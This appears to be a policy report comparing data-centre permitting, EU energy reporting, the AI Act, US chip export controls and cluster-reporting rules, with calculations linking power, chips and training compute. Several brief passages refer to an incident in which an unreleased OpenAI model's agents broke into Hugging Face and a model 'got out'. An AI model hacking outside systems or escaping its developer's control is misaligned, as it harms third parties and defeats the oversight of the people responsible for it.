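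Permitting agencies did not respond, but attorneys general did. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and Pennsylvania's joined a coalition demanding more information. The Pennsylvania office's statement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, describes the model as "released", but it never was. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found.

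Public nuisance is an old remedy for smoke, smells and other harm that spreads from someone's property, and the US Supreme Court drew on nuisance law when it upheld zoning in *Euclid v. Ambler* (1926). California is now using public nuisance to challenge how OpenAI tests its models. If the claim succeeds, a court could order OpenAI to change its testing even though no permit is involved, but only after the harm has occurred.

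### Which obstacles a statute could remove

| Obstacle | Could a statute remove it? | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Missing legal authority | Yes | Agencies would still need evidence for each refusal |
| Federal preemption | Yes, if Congress lets stricter state rules stand | Lawsuits over which rules are stricter |
| Secrecy | Mostly | The risk of leaks |
| Timing | Mostly, through continuing duties | No test results for a model that does not exist yet |
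| Mixed use | Partly, through reports on large runs | The need to verify the reports |
| Lack of expertise | Partly, through a national testing body | The limits of the tests themselves |
| Harm far from the site | Partly, through a national rule | Training in other countries |

Legal authority would be the simplest to change. Virginia's legislature, for example, could add model safety to the matters a county board may consider. New York already has state-level powers over both data-centre permits and frontier developers. Its governor issued a one-year moratorium on data-centre permits in 2026 (Faegre Drinker, 2026), and its RAISE Act creates an office to oversee frontier developers. The legislature could require the state's permitting agencies to consult that office. Counties would then not need to understand the models themselves.

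Authority to consider model safety would be of little use to a board without reliable test results. The board would have to guess, and the developer would have a good chance of overturning a refusal in court. A national body could supply results, but tests can miss dangerous behaviour. OpenAI, for example, watched its own models for weeks, with full access to them, before it understood what they were doing.

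Congress also can't do much about training abroad. A national rule would stop developers from playing one county or state against another, but a company that found it too strict could still look for power and land overseas.

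## Separate European Union rules for data centres and for models

American counties, states and Congress divide authority over data centre sites and AI models. If this division were the main reason for the gap between the rules for sites and the rules for models, a government with authority over both should have closed it. The European Union (EU) comes close to having that authority. Its legislature adopted reporting duties for data centres in 2023 and the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, runs the database of data centres and enforces the AI Act's rules on the most capable models.

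National and local authorities still grant building permits, so powers are divided in the EU too. Even so, the legislature could have connected the records on data centres with those on models, because one institution can obtain both. The data-centre rules are meant to save energy and the AI Act to make products safe, and neither law directs officials from a site to a model or from a model to a site.

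### What a data centre reports

The Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centre operators to report on their energy use. Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 sets out the details. It entered into force on 6 June 2024 and covers sites whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kW, according to DLA Piper (2024). Operators report to the European database directly or through a national platform, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a page by the trade association EUDCA. The first reports, covering 2023, were due on 15 September 2024, and later ones are due each May.

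An operator gives the site's name and municipality, its owner and operator, and 24 indicators:

| Group | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Size | Installed power of the computing equipment; total floor area; floor area of the computer rooms |
| Energy | Total consumption; consumption of the computing equipment; services to the grid; battery capacity |
| Water, heat and cooling | Total water; drinking water; waste heat reused; its temperature; temperature of the air entering the servers; refrigerants; local need for cooling |
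| Renewable energy | Total; from certificates; from purchase agreements; generated on site |
| Computing capacity | Servers; storage |
| Data traffic | Incoming and outgoing bandwidth; incoming and outgoing data |

The European Commission also requires operators to keep a record of their measurement points and devices for at least ten years, so an inspector could later check how a site arrived at its figures.

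The 500 kW threshold is low enough to cover nearly any site where a company would train a large model. At 1.4 kW per chip, 500 kW supports about 360 H100s, which would need more than two years to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP, the AI Act's threshold for a training run. NVIDIA's Rubin chips shorten this to about a year at 16-bit precision, or 83 days on the optimistic 8-bit assumptions. Newer chips therefore allow more training below 500 kW, but this threshold is still much less likely to miss a large training run than the Texas threshold of 75 MW.

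The indicators provide little information about AI. The server figure is not in FLOP/s, and the operator does not list its AI chips or its customers. The European Commission intended the data to help governments plan and to judge how sustainable a data centre is, and a list of customers would not help much with either.

*Why the EU's Data Center Boom Is a Black Box* (Jahangir, 2026) cites Commission data showing that a significant share of the operators who should report to the database have not done so. A safety official therefore could not conclude from a missing entry that a site was small or did not exist. Some reports may also be incomplete because, according to the Uptime Institute, operators could leave out figures for 2023 if they had no system for collecting them.

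Outsiders get even less information. The directive requires member states to make operators publish information on their energy performance, and the EU database contains it in aggregated form, according to a draft regulation on data-centre labels (European Commission, 2026). But an investigation by the journalists' group Investigate Europe, described by Jahangir, found that a confidentiality clause lets companies keep each site's energy and water use from the public. The Commission added the clause after industry lobbying. The clause matters more to residents and researchers than to a safety regulator, which could receive the data confidentially if the law allowed it.

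### What a developer reports

The AI Act places its duties on the company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever that company trained it. Article 51 creates a class of models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in California's law on frontier models. A 100 MW site full of H100s can reach the EU threshold in about four days.

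The threshold only creates a presumption. A developer can argue that its model does not pose such risks despite the compute used to train it, and the Commission can add a model trained with less compute to the class because of its capabilities. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve hardware well in advance, so they will often know before training ends. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, report serious incidents, and test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.

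The developer must also protect the model and its "physical infrastructure" against cyberattacks. This is the closest the AI Act comes to regulating a training site. But the duty falls on the developer even if a cloud company owns the building, so the developer has to secure the owner's cooperation by contract.

Every developer of a general-purpose model, apart from some that release theirs openly, must keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. Annex XI of the AI Act lists the contents, including the compute used for training, the training time and the model's energy consumption, which the developer may estimate from the compute if it doesn't know the figure.

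The Commission's July 2025 guidelines let developers calculate training compute from the number of chips, their peak speed, their utilisation and the length of the run. The same quantities connect a site's power to its training capacity. A developer that uses this method has already counted its chips, and the AI Office can ask the developer how it reached the result.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents and information from the developer and, if the answers are not enough, evaluate the model. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

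These powers apply only to the developer and its model. The AI Office cannot use them to request information from the data centre's owner, and it cannot order the owner to switch off a cluster.

### Matching a model to a site

An official in the AI Office who wants to know where a developer trained a particular model can consult the developer's documentation and the site's entry in the database, if the Commission's energy department is allowed to share it.

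| | Site's entry | Model's documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies it | Data-centre operator | Developer |
| Who receives it | Energy officials | AI Office, on request |
| Compute | No figure in FLOP | Total for training |
| Energy | Whole site, one calendar year | One model, measured or estimated |
| Location | Municipality | Not listed |
| Other company involved | Customers not listed | Data-centre owner not listed |
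| Shared reference number | None | None |

Energy is the only quantity that appears on both sides. For a training run of $C$ FLOP on chips that need power $p$ each and have peak speed $F$ and utilisation $u$, the energy is:

$$E = \frac{C \times p}{F \times u}$$

A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP on H100s uses about 97 gigawatt-hours (GWh), assuming the earlier values of 1.4 kW, $10^{15}$ FLOP/s and 40 percent. A site with 100 MW of computing equipment can use up to 876 GWh in a year. The run would be 11 percent of that, and an annual total would not show it separately from the site's other work.

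If the whole run took place at one site in one year, the official could rule out every site whose computing equipment used less than 97 GWh. Every site with an average load above 11 MW would remain. For a run at the AI Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, the cut-off falls to an average load of about 1.1 MW, which excludes hardly any site of interest.

Even this weak test can fail, because the compute in the model's documentation is cumulative. It can include synthetic data generation and later fine-tuning, which the developer may have done elsewhere or in another year. The site report also comes late. For a run that starts in January 2026, it is due in May 2027, long after the developer should have notified the AI Office.

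A reliable match would require the developer to list each site it used, with the dates, the number and type of chips, and the energy consumed there. The database would have to give each site a permanent reference number for the developer to quote. The AI Office would need permission to see individual site entries. To verify the developer's figures, it would also need the operator's monthly energy data or a separate reading for each large customer, because an annual total is too coarse.

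The model's documentation would be the easiest place to start. The AI Act lets the Commission amend Annex XI as technology develops, and the annex already requires "other relevant details" of the training, which the AI Office could try to interpret as including the location. Adding tenants' names to the database would be harder. The Commission wrote the database regulation under a law about energy efficiency, so it would have to explain how an AI developer's name helps to rate a building's sustainability.

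Matching a model's documentation to a data centre's entry in the EU database would let the AI Office check the compute figure, which otherwise comes from the developer alone. It would also identify the infrastructure that the developer must protect. The main limit is that the database covers only sites in the EU, while the largest in Epoch AI's ranking, such as New Carlisle and Abilene, are in the United States. If a model were trained in Abilene and sold in Paris, the AI Office would have no site entry to compare with its documentation.

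Training a model in the EU does not necessarily bring it under the AI Act. If a company trained a model there for its own research and never offered it to anyone, the data centre would report its electricity use, but the Act mostly exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. The Act would probably not have applied to the unreleased OpenAI prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, even if OpenAI had trained it in the EU.

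### Faster permits under the Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU is writing a law about both data centres and frontier AI, which gives it an opportunity to join its rules on the two. The European Commission published the proposal, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), on 3 June. It is meant to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud companies. It also aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*.

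Under the proposal, each member state where companies are building data centres would designate at least one "acceleration zone" within six months of the law entering into force. Governments would choose zones based on factors such as grid capacity, network connections, the reuse of waste heat and available former industrial land. They would carry out environmental and planning assessments for the whole zone in advance and issue a single baseline permit for it. An individual project would need further permits only for what the baseline permit leaves out, such as its grid connection, and the authorities would have at most 12 months to decide. Mondaq's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* gives a target of less than 18 months for projects outside the zones by 2030.

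The baseline permit resembles the by-right approval that Loudoun County ended in March 2025. In both cases the authorities settle most questions before they know what the project is, so they are even less likely to consider the tenant and its models. A member state that wanted to add a permit for model safety would have to argue that the baseline permit does not cover training a model.

The faster procedure has no safety conditions concerning models. Member states would have to use 14 of the indicators from the European database for sustainability requirements in the zones. These indicators cover size, energy, water and cooling, but not server capacity, the indicator closest to compute.

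The Commission could also designate individual data centres as "strategic projects", which can receive public support. A project has to meet two of five criteria:

- It supports essential public services, including public safety and security.
- It is highly sustainable or innovative.
- It contributes to the security and stability of the electricity grid.
- It uses chips or other equipment designed or made in the EU.
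- It relieves a major shortage of compute capacity and helps the local economy.

"Security" here refers to public services and the power supply. A site could qualify with European chips and a large battery even if its main tenant had never tested a model for dangerous capabilities. The designation lasts for the project's expected lifetime, but the European Commission could withdraw it if the site stopped meeting the criteria. These ongoing criteria could also cover model safety, but under the proposal they do not.

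The omission is more surprising for "frontier AI priority projects", which would receive computing time from the EU and its member states. The proposal defines frontier AI as general models that approach, reach or exceed the state of the art. To qualify, a project must be pioneering, involve at least three member states and pool their computing resources. It does not have to submit a safety plan or test results. Requiring these would be easier to defend here than in a building permit, because a developer has no right to public computing time. Once the resulting model goes on the market, the AI Act applies to it like any other.

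The Commission discusses the AI Act in one short paragraph of its explanation of the proposal. It says the Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights but does not cover sovereignty, the proposal's main concern. The Commission thus presents the two as complementary and leaves model safety to the AI Act.

Under the proposal, cloud companies that want to serve the more sensitive parts of the public sector would need an independent audit, and the auditors would have access to "all relevant data and premises". They would mainly check whether a foreign government could obtain data or interrupt the service. The AI Office's powers over dangerous models, however, do not extend to these companies' buildings.

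One change, requiring the Commission to monitor the compute capacity available in the EU, could bring the regulation of data centres and of models closer in practice. Much of the new work would fall to the Commission's digital department, which also houses the AI Office, so the officials who supervise models would have colleagues measuring the hardware. However, the monitoring is intended to find shortages, so it would produce regional totals instead of records of training runs.

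### The proposal in Parliament

Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, the two members of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, presented their draft report in November 2026. They support the acceleration zones but want governments to inform local communities before selecting the zones, and want those communities to benefit directly, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). Sur in English's *EU aims to boost tech sector with more investment and less bureaucracy* reports that Solier also wants authorities to prioritise projects that contribute most to the country and region, instead of following the order of applications. Such a ranking would give officials a reason to ask what a site is for, though Solier was talking about economic value.

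Most of the other changes concern foreign control of cloud services. *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, an analysis by the British industry association techUK, describes a plan to extend the sovereignty assessments to private companies in critical sectors. It also reports that the member states' draft excludes defence and national security from the law, while the draft report would assign them the highest level of cloud protection. None of the amendments that techUK and Matheson describe would make a permit depend on the safety of models.

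Parliament's committees plan to vote in mid-March 2027 and the full Parliament in April. Parliament must then agree on a text with the member states. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* gives the fourth quarter of 2027 as the target for adoption. On that schedule, governments would have to designate the first acceleration zones around the middle of 2028.

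## US export controls on AI chips

US export controls regulate AI chips for reasons of national security, whereas the EU's data-centre database does not list the chips and American zoning, air and grid files don't have to. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which determine when a company needs a licence to send goods abroad, ship them from one foreign country to another, or pass them to a new user or a new use within a foreign country. A delivery to a data centre in Indiana is none of these, so it needs no licence.

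### How a chip comes under control

The first controls on AI chips came in letters to individual companies. On 26 August 2022 the government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia, according to Mondaq's *Recent Actions By Commerce Department Reiterates Increased Enforcement Of Export Restrictions*. BIS issued general rules that October and tightened them a year later. Whether a shipment needs a licence now depends on the chip's performance, destination, recipient and intended use.

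BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The October 2023 rule set the main threshold at 4,800. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the rule also replaced an earlier test of the speed of the links between chips with a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. The density test covers small, fast chips that a buyer could otherwise combine in large numbers.

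The same rule extended the licence requirement to 43 countries. The most restricted are the 22 in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. An exporter also needs a licence to supply a company based in one of these countries or in Macau, even if the chips are going somewhere else. A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by having a subsidiary in Singapore place the order.

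BIS can also add a company to its Entity List if it sees a significant risk that the company will act against US security or foreign policy. Suppliers then need a licence to send that company anything the regulations cover. Some uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, require a licence whatever the product if the exporter has "knowledge" of the use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can have knowledge of a use without being told about it.

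BIS decides on licences together with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. They presume denial for companies on the Entity List and decide many other applications case by case. For five countries that came under control in November 2026, they consider the effect on US security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These criteria do not include the applicant's record on testing AI models.

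### Security conditions for data centres abroad

Data centres buy chips repeatedly, and licensing each shipment separately is slow. In October 2024 BIS created a validated end-user programme that let suppliers ship to approved data centres without individual licences. BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that advanced models could make it easier to develop cyberweapons and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AI safety researchers worry about the same dangers, but BIS was concerned with models in the hands of foreign adversaries.

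An applicant had to give BIS:

- a list of current and potential customers, unless the law prevented this
- its arrangements for guarding the site and controlling staff access
- a cybersecurity plan, including logging, monitoring and the reporting of incidents
- a description of its network and service providers
- an account of how much compute each end use required
- a plan to keep prohibited technology and suppliers out

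The government of the host country had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe and secure. The operator had to accept on-site reviews by US officials and report to BIS twice a year. BIS could also require the site, as a condition of approval, to limit the computing power it provided to countries or companies of concern.

A safety regulator would want much of this information, but American permitting agencies have almost none of it. In Memphis, xAI had to tell the county about its turbines and their exhaust. To get approval under the programme for a site in the Persian Gulf with the same chips, it would have had to list its customers and let federal officials inspect the building. The usual explanation is that BIS was trying to keep chips and computing power from reaching China, and considered that risk greater abroad. As a result, the strictest conditions applied where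 the least frontier training took place. The industry consultant Jimmy Goodrich pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that most of the large training systems were in the United States.

That month the outgoing Biden administration published the much broader AI diffusion rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips to any country but exempted shipments to 18 allies and partners. For many other countries, officials would presume approval up to a national cap. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a further exception for orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient each year, or about 1,700 H100s.

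The diffusion rule also divided the data-centre programme in two. A company from the United States or certain allied countries could get a single authorisation to build almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country elsewhere. Other companies could apply for authorisation in a particular country, up to a set amount of computing power. BIS wrote separate requirements partly because the building's owner, its security provider, the chips' owner and the chips' user may all be different companies.

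The rule was the first to control the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations. A developer would have needed a licence to send these weights to many countries, but not to train such a model or release a chatbot based on it.

None of this took effect in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave them until January 2026 to meet some security requirements. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The formal rescission came in November 2026 and also abolished the data-centre programme. The standard list of security requirements for foreign sites no longer exists, though BIS can still attach conditions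 to individual licences.

### H200 sales and rented computing power

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let NVIDIA sell its H200, which has the same total processing performance as the H100 but more memory, to approved customers in China. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and NVIDIA has since said it stopped H200 shipments to China.

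If all 880,000 chips were H200s that drew 1.4 kW each, they would need about 1,200 MW, more than the computing equipment uses at any single site in Epoch AI's ranking. They could finish a $10^{26}$ FLOP training run in a little over three days.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" in China, but did not expressly state that this included chips used to sell computing time to such an entity.

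The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim rule on remote access to AI chips on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s or H200s according to *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), which cites TechCrunch.

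The 750 chips need roughly 1 MW, which is very little for a training site, and at 16-bit precision they would take more than ten years to perform $10^{26}$ FLOP. If a company rented just under 750 chips from each of several data centres and used them for one training run, the centres would be sharing workloads, and the rule adds up the capacity of centres that do so. Unlike a limit in megawatts, the threshold does not become weaker as chips use less power. About 86 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs are enough to reach it, going by their 8-bit speed.

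The rule still applies after delivery. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change. Centres that already had such customers must get a licence by mid-February 2027 or face restrictions on future exports. Suppliers must ask foreign data centres who their customers are and who owns them, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The United States has also considered customer checks for its own cloud companies, but this rule does not impose them.

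Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Exports to companies with American parents are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report of the recipient, chip model, TPP and quantity. No export rule requires a similar report for chips that these companies install in the United States.

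Lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority for all of its restrictions on remote access to AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and that it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over such services. The House passed the bill, but it hasn't become law. BIS now argues that switching chips to a prohibited use counts as an in-country transfer, which existing law covers. It also maintains that exporting chips to serve a Chinese company remotely has required a licence since 2023, a claim that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable. BIS has a stronger legal case for regulating new exports, where it can set conditions before the chips leave, than for regulating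 a foreign operator that had no part in the original sale.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, began as a spin-off of a Chinese games company. It bought about $4.6 billion of NVIDIA equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. US officials began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed was also diverting chips to China.

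Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that the Commerce Department asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025 and that NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months later. By then The New York Times had reported that US officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive close to NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the accusation groundless.

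Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that BIS listed six other companies at the same time as Megaspeed, including a Singapore unit of Alibaba. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba denies that its unit diverted chips. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but had not charged Megaspeed by late November.

Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, argued that blacklisting Megaspeed would have almost no effect. BIS had left out the footnote it normally uses to cover foreign-made chips, and TSMC makes most of NVIDIA's chips in Taiwan. BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is unlawful, wherever the chip was made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate provision already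 covers the most powerful chips worldwide, which supports BIS's position on those chips. McGuire's criticism is stronger for less powerful chips.

The listing stops new supplies but does not reveal where Megaspeed's existing chips are. Malaysia, where two of the listed companies operate, plans to tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven. Its trade minister has also said that data centres will have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use.

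### Checking where a chip is

One proposed answer to smuggling is to have the chips prove their location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware, and the server measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the response time $t$ limits the distance $d$ between the two:

$$d \leq \frac{c \times t}{2}$$

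Here $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, and the division by two accounts for the return journey. Each millisecond of response time therefore adds at most 150 km to the chip's possible distance from the server. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is less than 1,500 km away. It can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, because an answer from there would take at least 30 milliseconds. Servers in several places can narrow the area further.

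Although a fast response is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, a slow one proves little, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. A chip in Singapore on a congested network could take 40 milliseconds to respond. If smugglers managed to copy the chip's secret key, they could also defeat the check by leaving a cheap device in Singapore to respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, but it may also be broken or switched off, so someone would still have to visit the data centre.

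The location check could have helped show whether chips had left Southeast Asia, but that was only part of the suspicion against Megaspeed. Chips that stayed in a Malaysian data centre and ran jobs for Alibaba would have passed, because the chip's response contains no information about the customer or the work. Location checks can therefore confirm where chips are but not what anyone trains on them.

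### The chip bills and their critics

The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventory (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict sales of the most powerful chips to China and other countries of concern, as well as remote access to those chips. The version introduced in the House would also require the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain licences, which Congress could then block by joint resolution. A House committee approved that version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

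The sponsors want to pass both as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, together with the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. The Senate's version included all three, but the House's had no comparable provisions, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include them, the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence authorization bill every year for half a century.

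According to Eastland, the revised OVERWATCH Act includes a ban of at least 18 months on chips comparable to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which is newer than the H200. Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent. Both wrote before the final text was released.

NVIDIA and its allies have objected to chip tracking on technical grounds. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA has since weakened this objection by announcing, on 30 November, that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. This suggests that tracking is practical for customers who cooperate, but it does not show that the software would withstand a smuggler who controls the machine, which is the harder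 problem and the one the bill is meant to solve.

Critics also argue that the controls help China's chipmakers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the chip controls to a 1998 decision, which he voted for, to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and the US industry lost business. He sees the same happening with chips, pointing to Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

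Supporters of the controls can answer that advanced chips are harder to replace than satellite parts, because so few companies can make them or the machines that produce them. The MATCH Act is an attempt to keep them hard to replace. Huawei's figures also count chips, not computing power, so they don't show how much of the performance gap it has closed. But China does have a growing alternative to American chips, and American companies lose income from every sale that goes to Huawei. NVIDIA already tells its investors to expect no revenue from China.

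Supporters and opponents of the bills disagree about how to weigh lost sales against a Chinese military advantage. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, who sponsor the OVERWATCH Act, want to close every route by which China gets advanced chips. Their opponents want more of the world to build on American chips and software. Neither side is asking for safety tests from the companies that could still buy the chips.

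### Training by a lawful owner

Export controls come closest to addressing the danger of a particular model in a policy statement BIS issued in May 2025. It warned that a foreign company could be added to the Entity List for training a model on behalf of a Chinese company if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning depends on both the model's possible use and the customer's nationality. An American developer would not need a licence to train an equally dangerous model for itself in Texas.

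The November 2026 rule exempts only one kind of AI, systems that recommend products or content, on the ground that they pose less of a threat to national security. For all other models, BIS looks at how much computing power the restricted company receives and does not require test results.

US export controls on AI chips do not address incidents like OpenAI's in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents were working for the chips' lawful user, so there was no forbidden customer to detect. If the 2024 data-centre programme had applied within the US, federal officials would have had a description of the cluster's network. But they would have been looking for ways a foreign adversary could get in, rather than for ways a model could get out, as one did in July.

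## Duties to report large clusters and identify their users

A data centre abroad had to list its customers and admit American inspectors to join the 2024 export programme, but data centres in the United States had no such duty. Between October 2023 and December 2024, President Biden, California's legislature and five senators each tried to require the owners of the largest clusters to report the clusters' locations, identify their users, or both.

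President Biden's order, the California bill and the federal bill all set the threshold for clusters at a capacity of $10^{20}$ operations a second. None of their measures is in force. President Trump revoked the order, Governor Newsom vetoed the California bill, and the Senate never voted on the federal one.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from developers and cluster owners (Federal Register, 2023).

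Developers working on "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security or public health, had to describe their current and planned training, state who owned and held the weights, and explain how they protected the training and the weights from attack. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until the department set its own criteria, these duties applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or $10^{23}$ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA.

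Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order defined such a cluster as a set of machines in one data centre, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of $10^{20}$ operations per second for training AI. A company that owned a cluster but developed no models still had to report it.

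The Commerce Department was therefore supposed to receive both the locations of the largest clusters and the test results of the largest models. Officials in Loudoun County, Memphis and Texas do not receive the test results, and the European Commission receives nothing that links the results to the clusters. The order did not require cluster owners to name their users or model developers to name the sites they used, but the department could have asked them for this information.

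Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence and inspect a company's premises. The order used the act only to collect information, so a developer that reported alarming test results would have met its duty and could have carried on training.

### The cluster threshold in chips and megawatts

The number of chips in a cluster of $10^{20}$ FLOP/s depends on $F$, the peak speed of one chip:

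$$N = \frac{10^{20}}{F}$$

An H100 does about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so a cluster needs 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. With 8-bit numbers each chip is twice as fast, so 50,000 are enough. Multiplying the number of chips by the power each one needs gives the site's power demand. The figures for H100s below include cooling, but those for Rubin may not.

| Chip and number format | Peak FLOP/s per chip | Chips needed | Power |
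|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | $1 \times 10^{15}$ | 100,000 | 170–200 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | $2 \times 10^{15}$ | 50,000 | 85–100 MW |
| H100, 8-bit with sparsity | $4 \times 10^{15}$ | 25,000 | 43–50 MW |
| Rubin, 16-bit | $4 \times 10^{15}$ | 25,000 | 63 MW |
| Rubin, 8-bit | $17.5 \times 10^{15}$ | 5,700 | 14 MW |

Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out that the order did not say which number format counts, and considered 16-bit the most likely. The Commerce Department's draft rule of September 2024, published in the Federal Register, would have settled two other questions. Owners would have had to use the chip's speed "without sparsity", a technique that skips multiplications by zero and can double the speed, which manufacturers often advertise. They would also have had to count a multiplication followed by an addition,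 the basic step in training, as two operations. Counting it as one would have doubled the number of chips needed to reach the threshold.

The draft still did not name a number format. An owner could have argued for the 16-bit speed, but "theoretical maximum" fits the 8-bit speed better, because developers do train models with 8-bit numbers.

Whether the first Colossus cluster, with its 100,000 GPUs, exceeded the threshold depends on the numerical precision used to measure its computing speed. If all the GPUs were H100s, which peak at 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit, the cluster's peak was $9.89 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s, about 1 percent below the threshold. In 8-bit, its peak was almost twice the threshold.

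A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at 40 percent utilisation, needs 29 days for a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP. A cluster a quarter of that size needs about 116 days, which is still a realistic length for a frontier run. A developer could therefore have had to report a model trained on a cluster that the owner did not have to report. The government would then have known about the model but had no independent record of the hardware.

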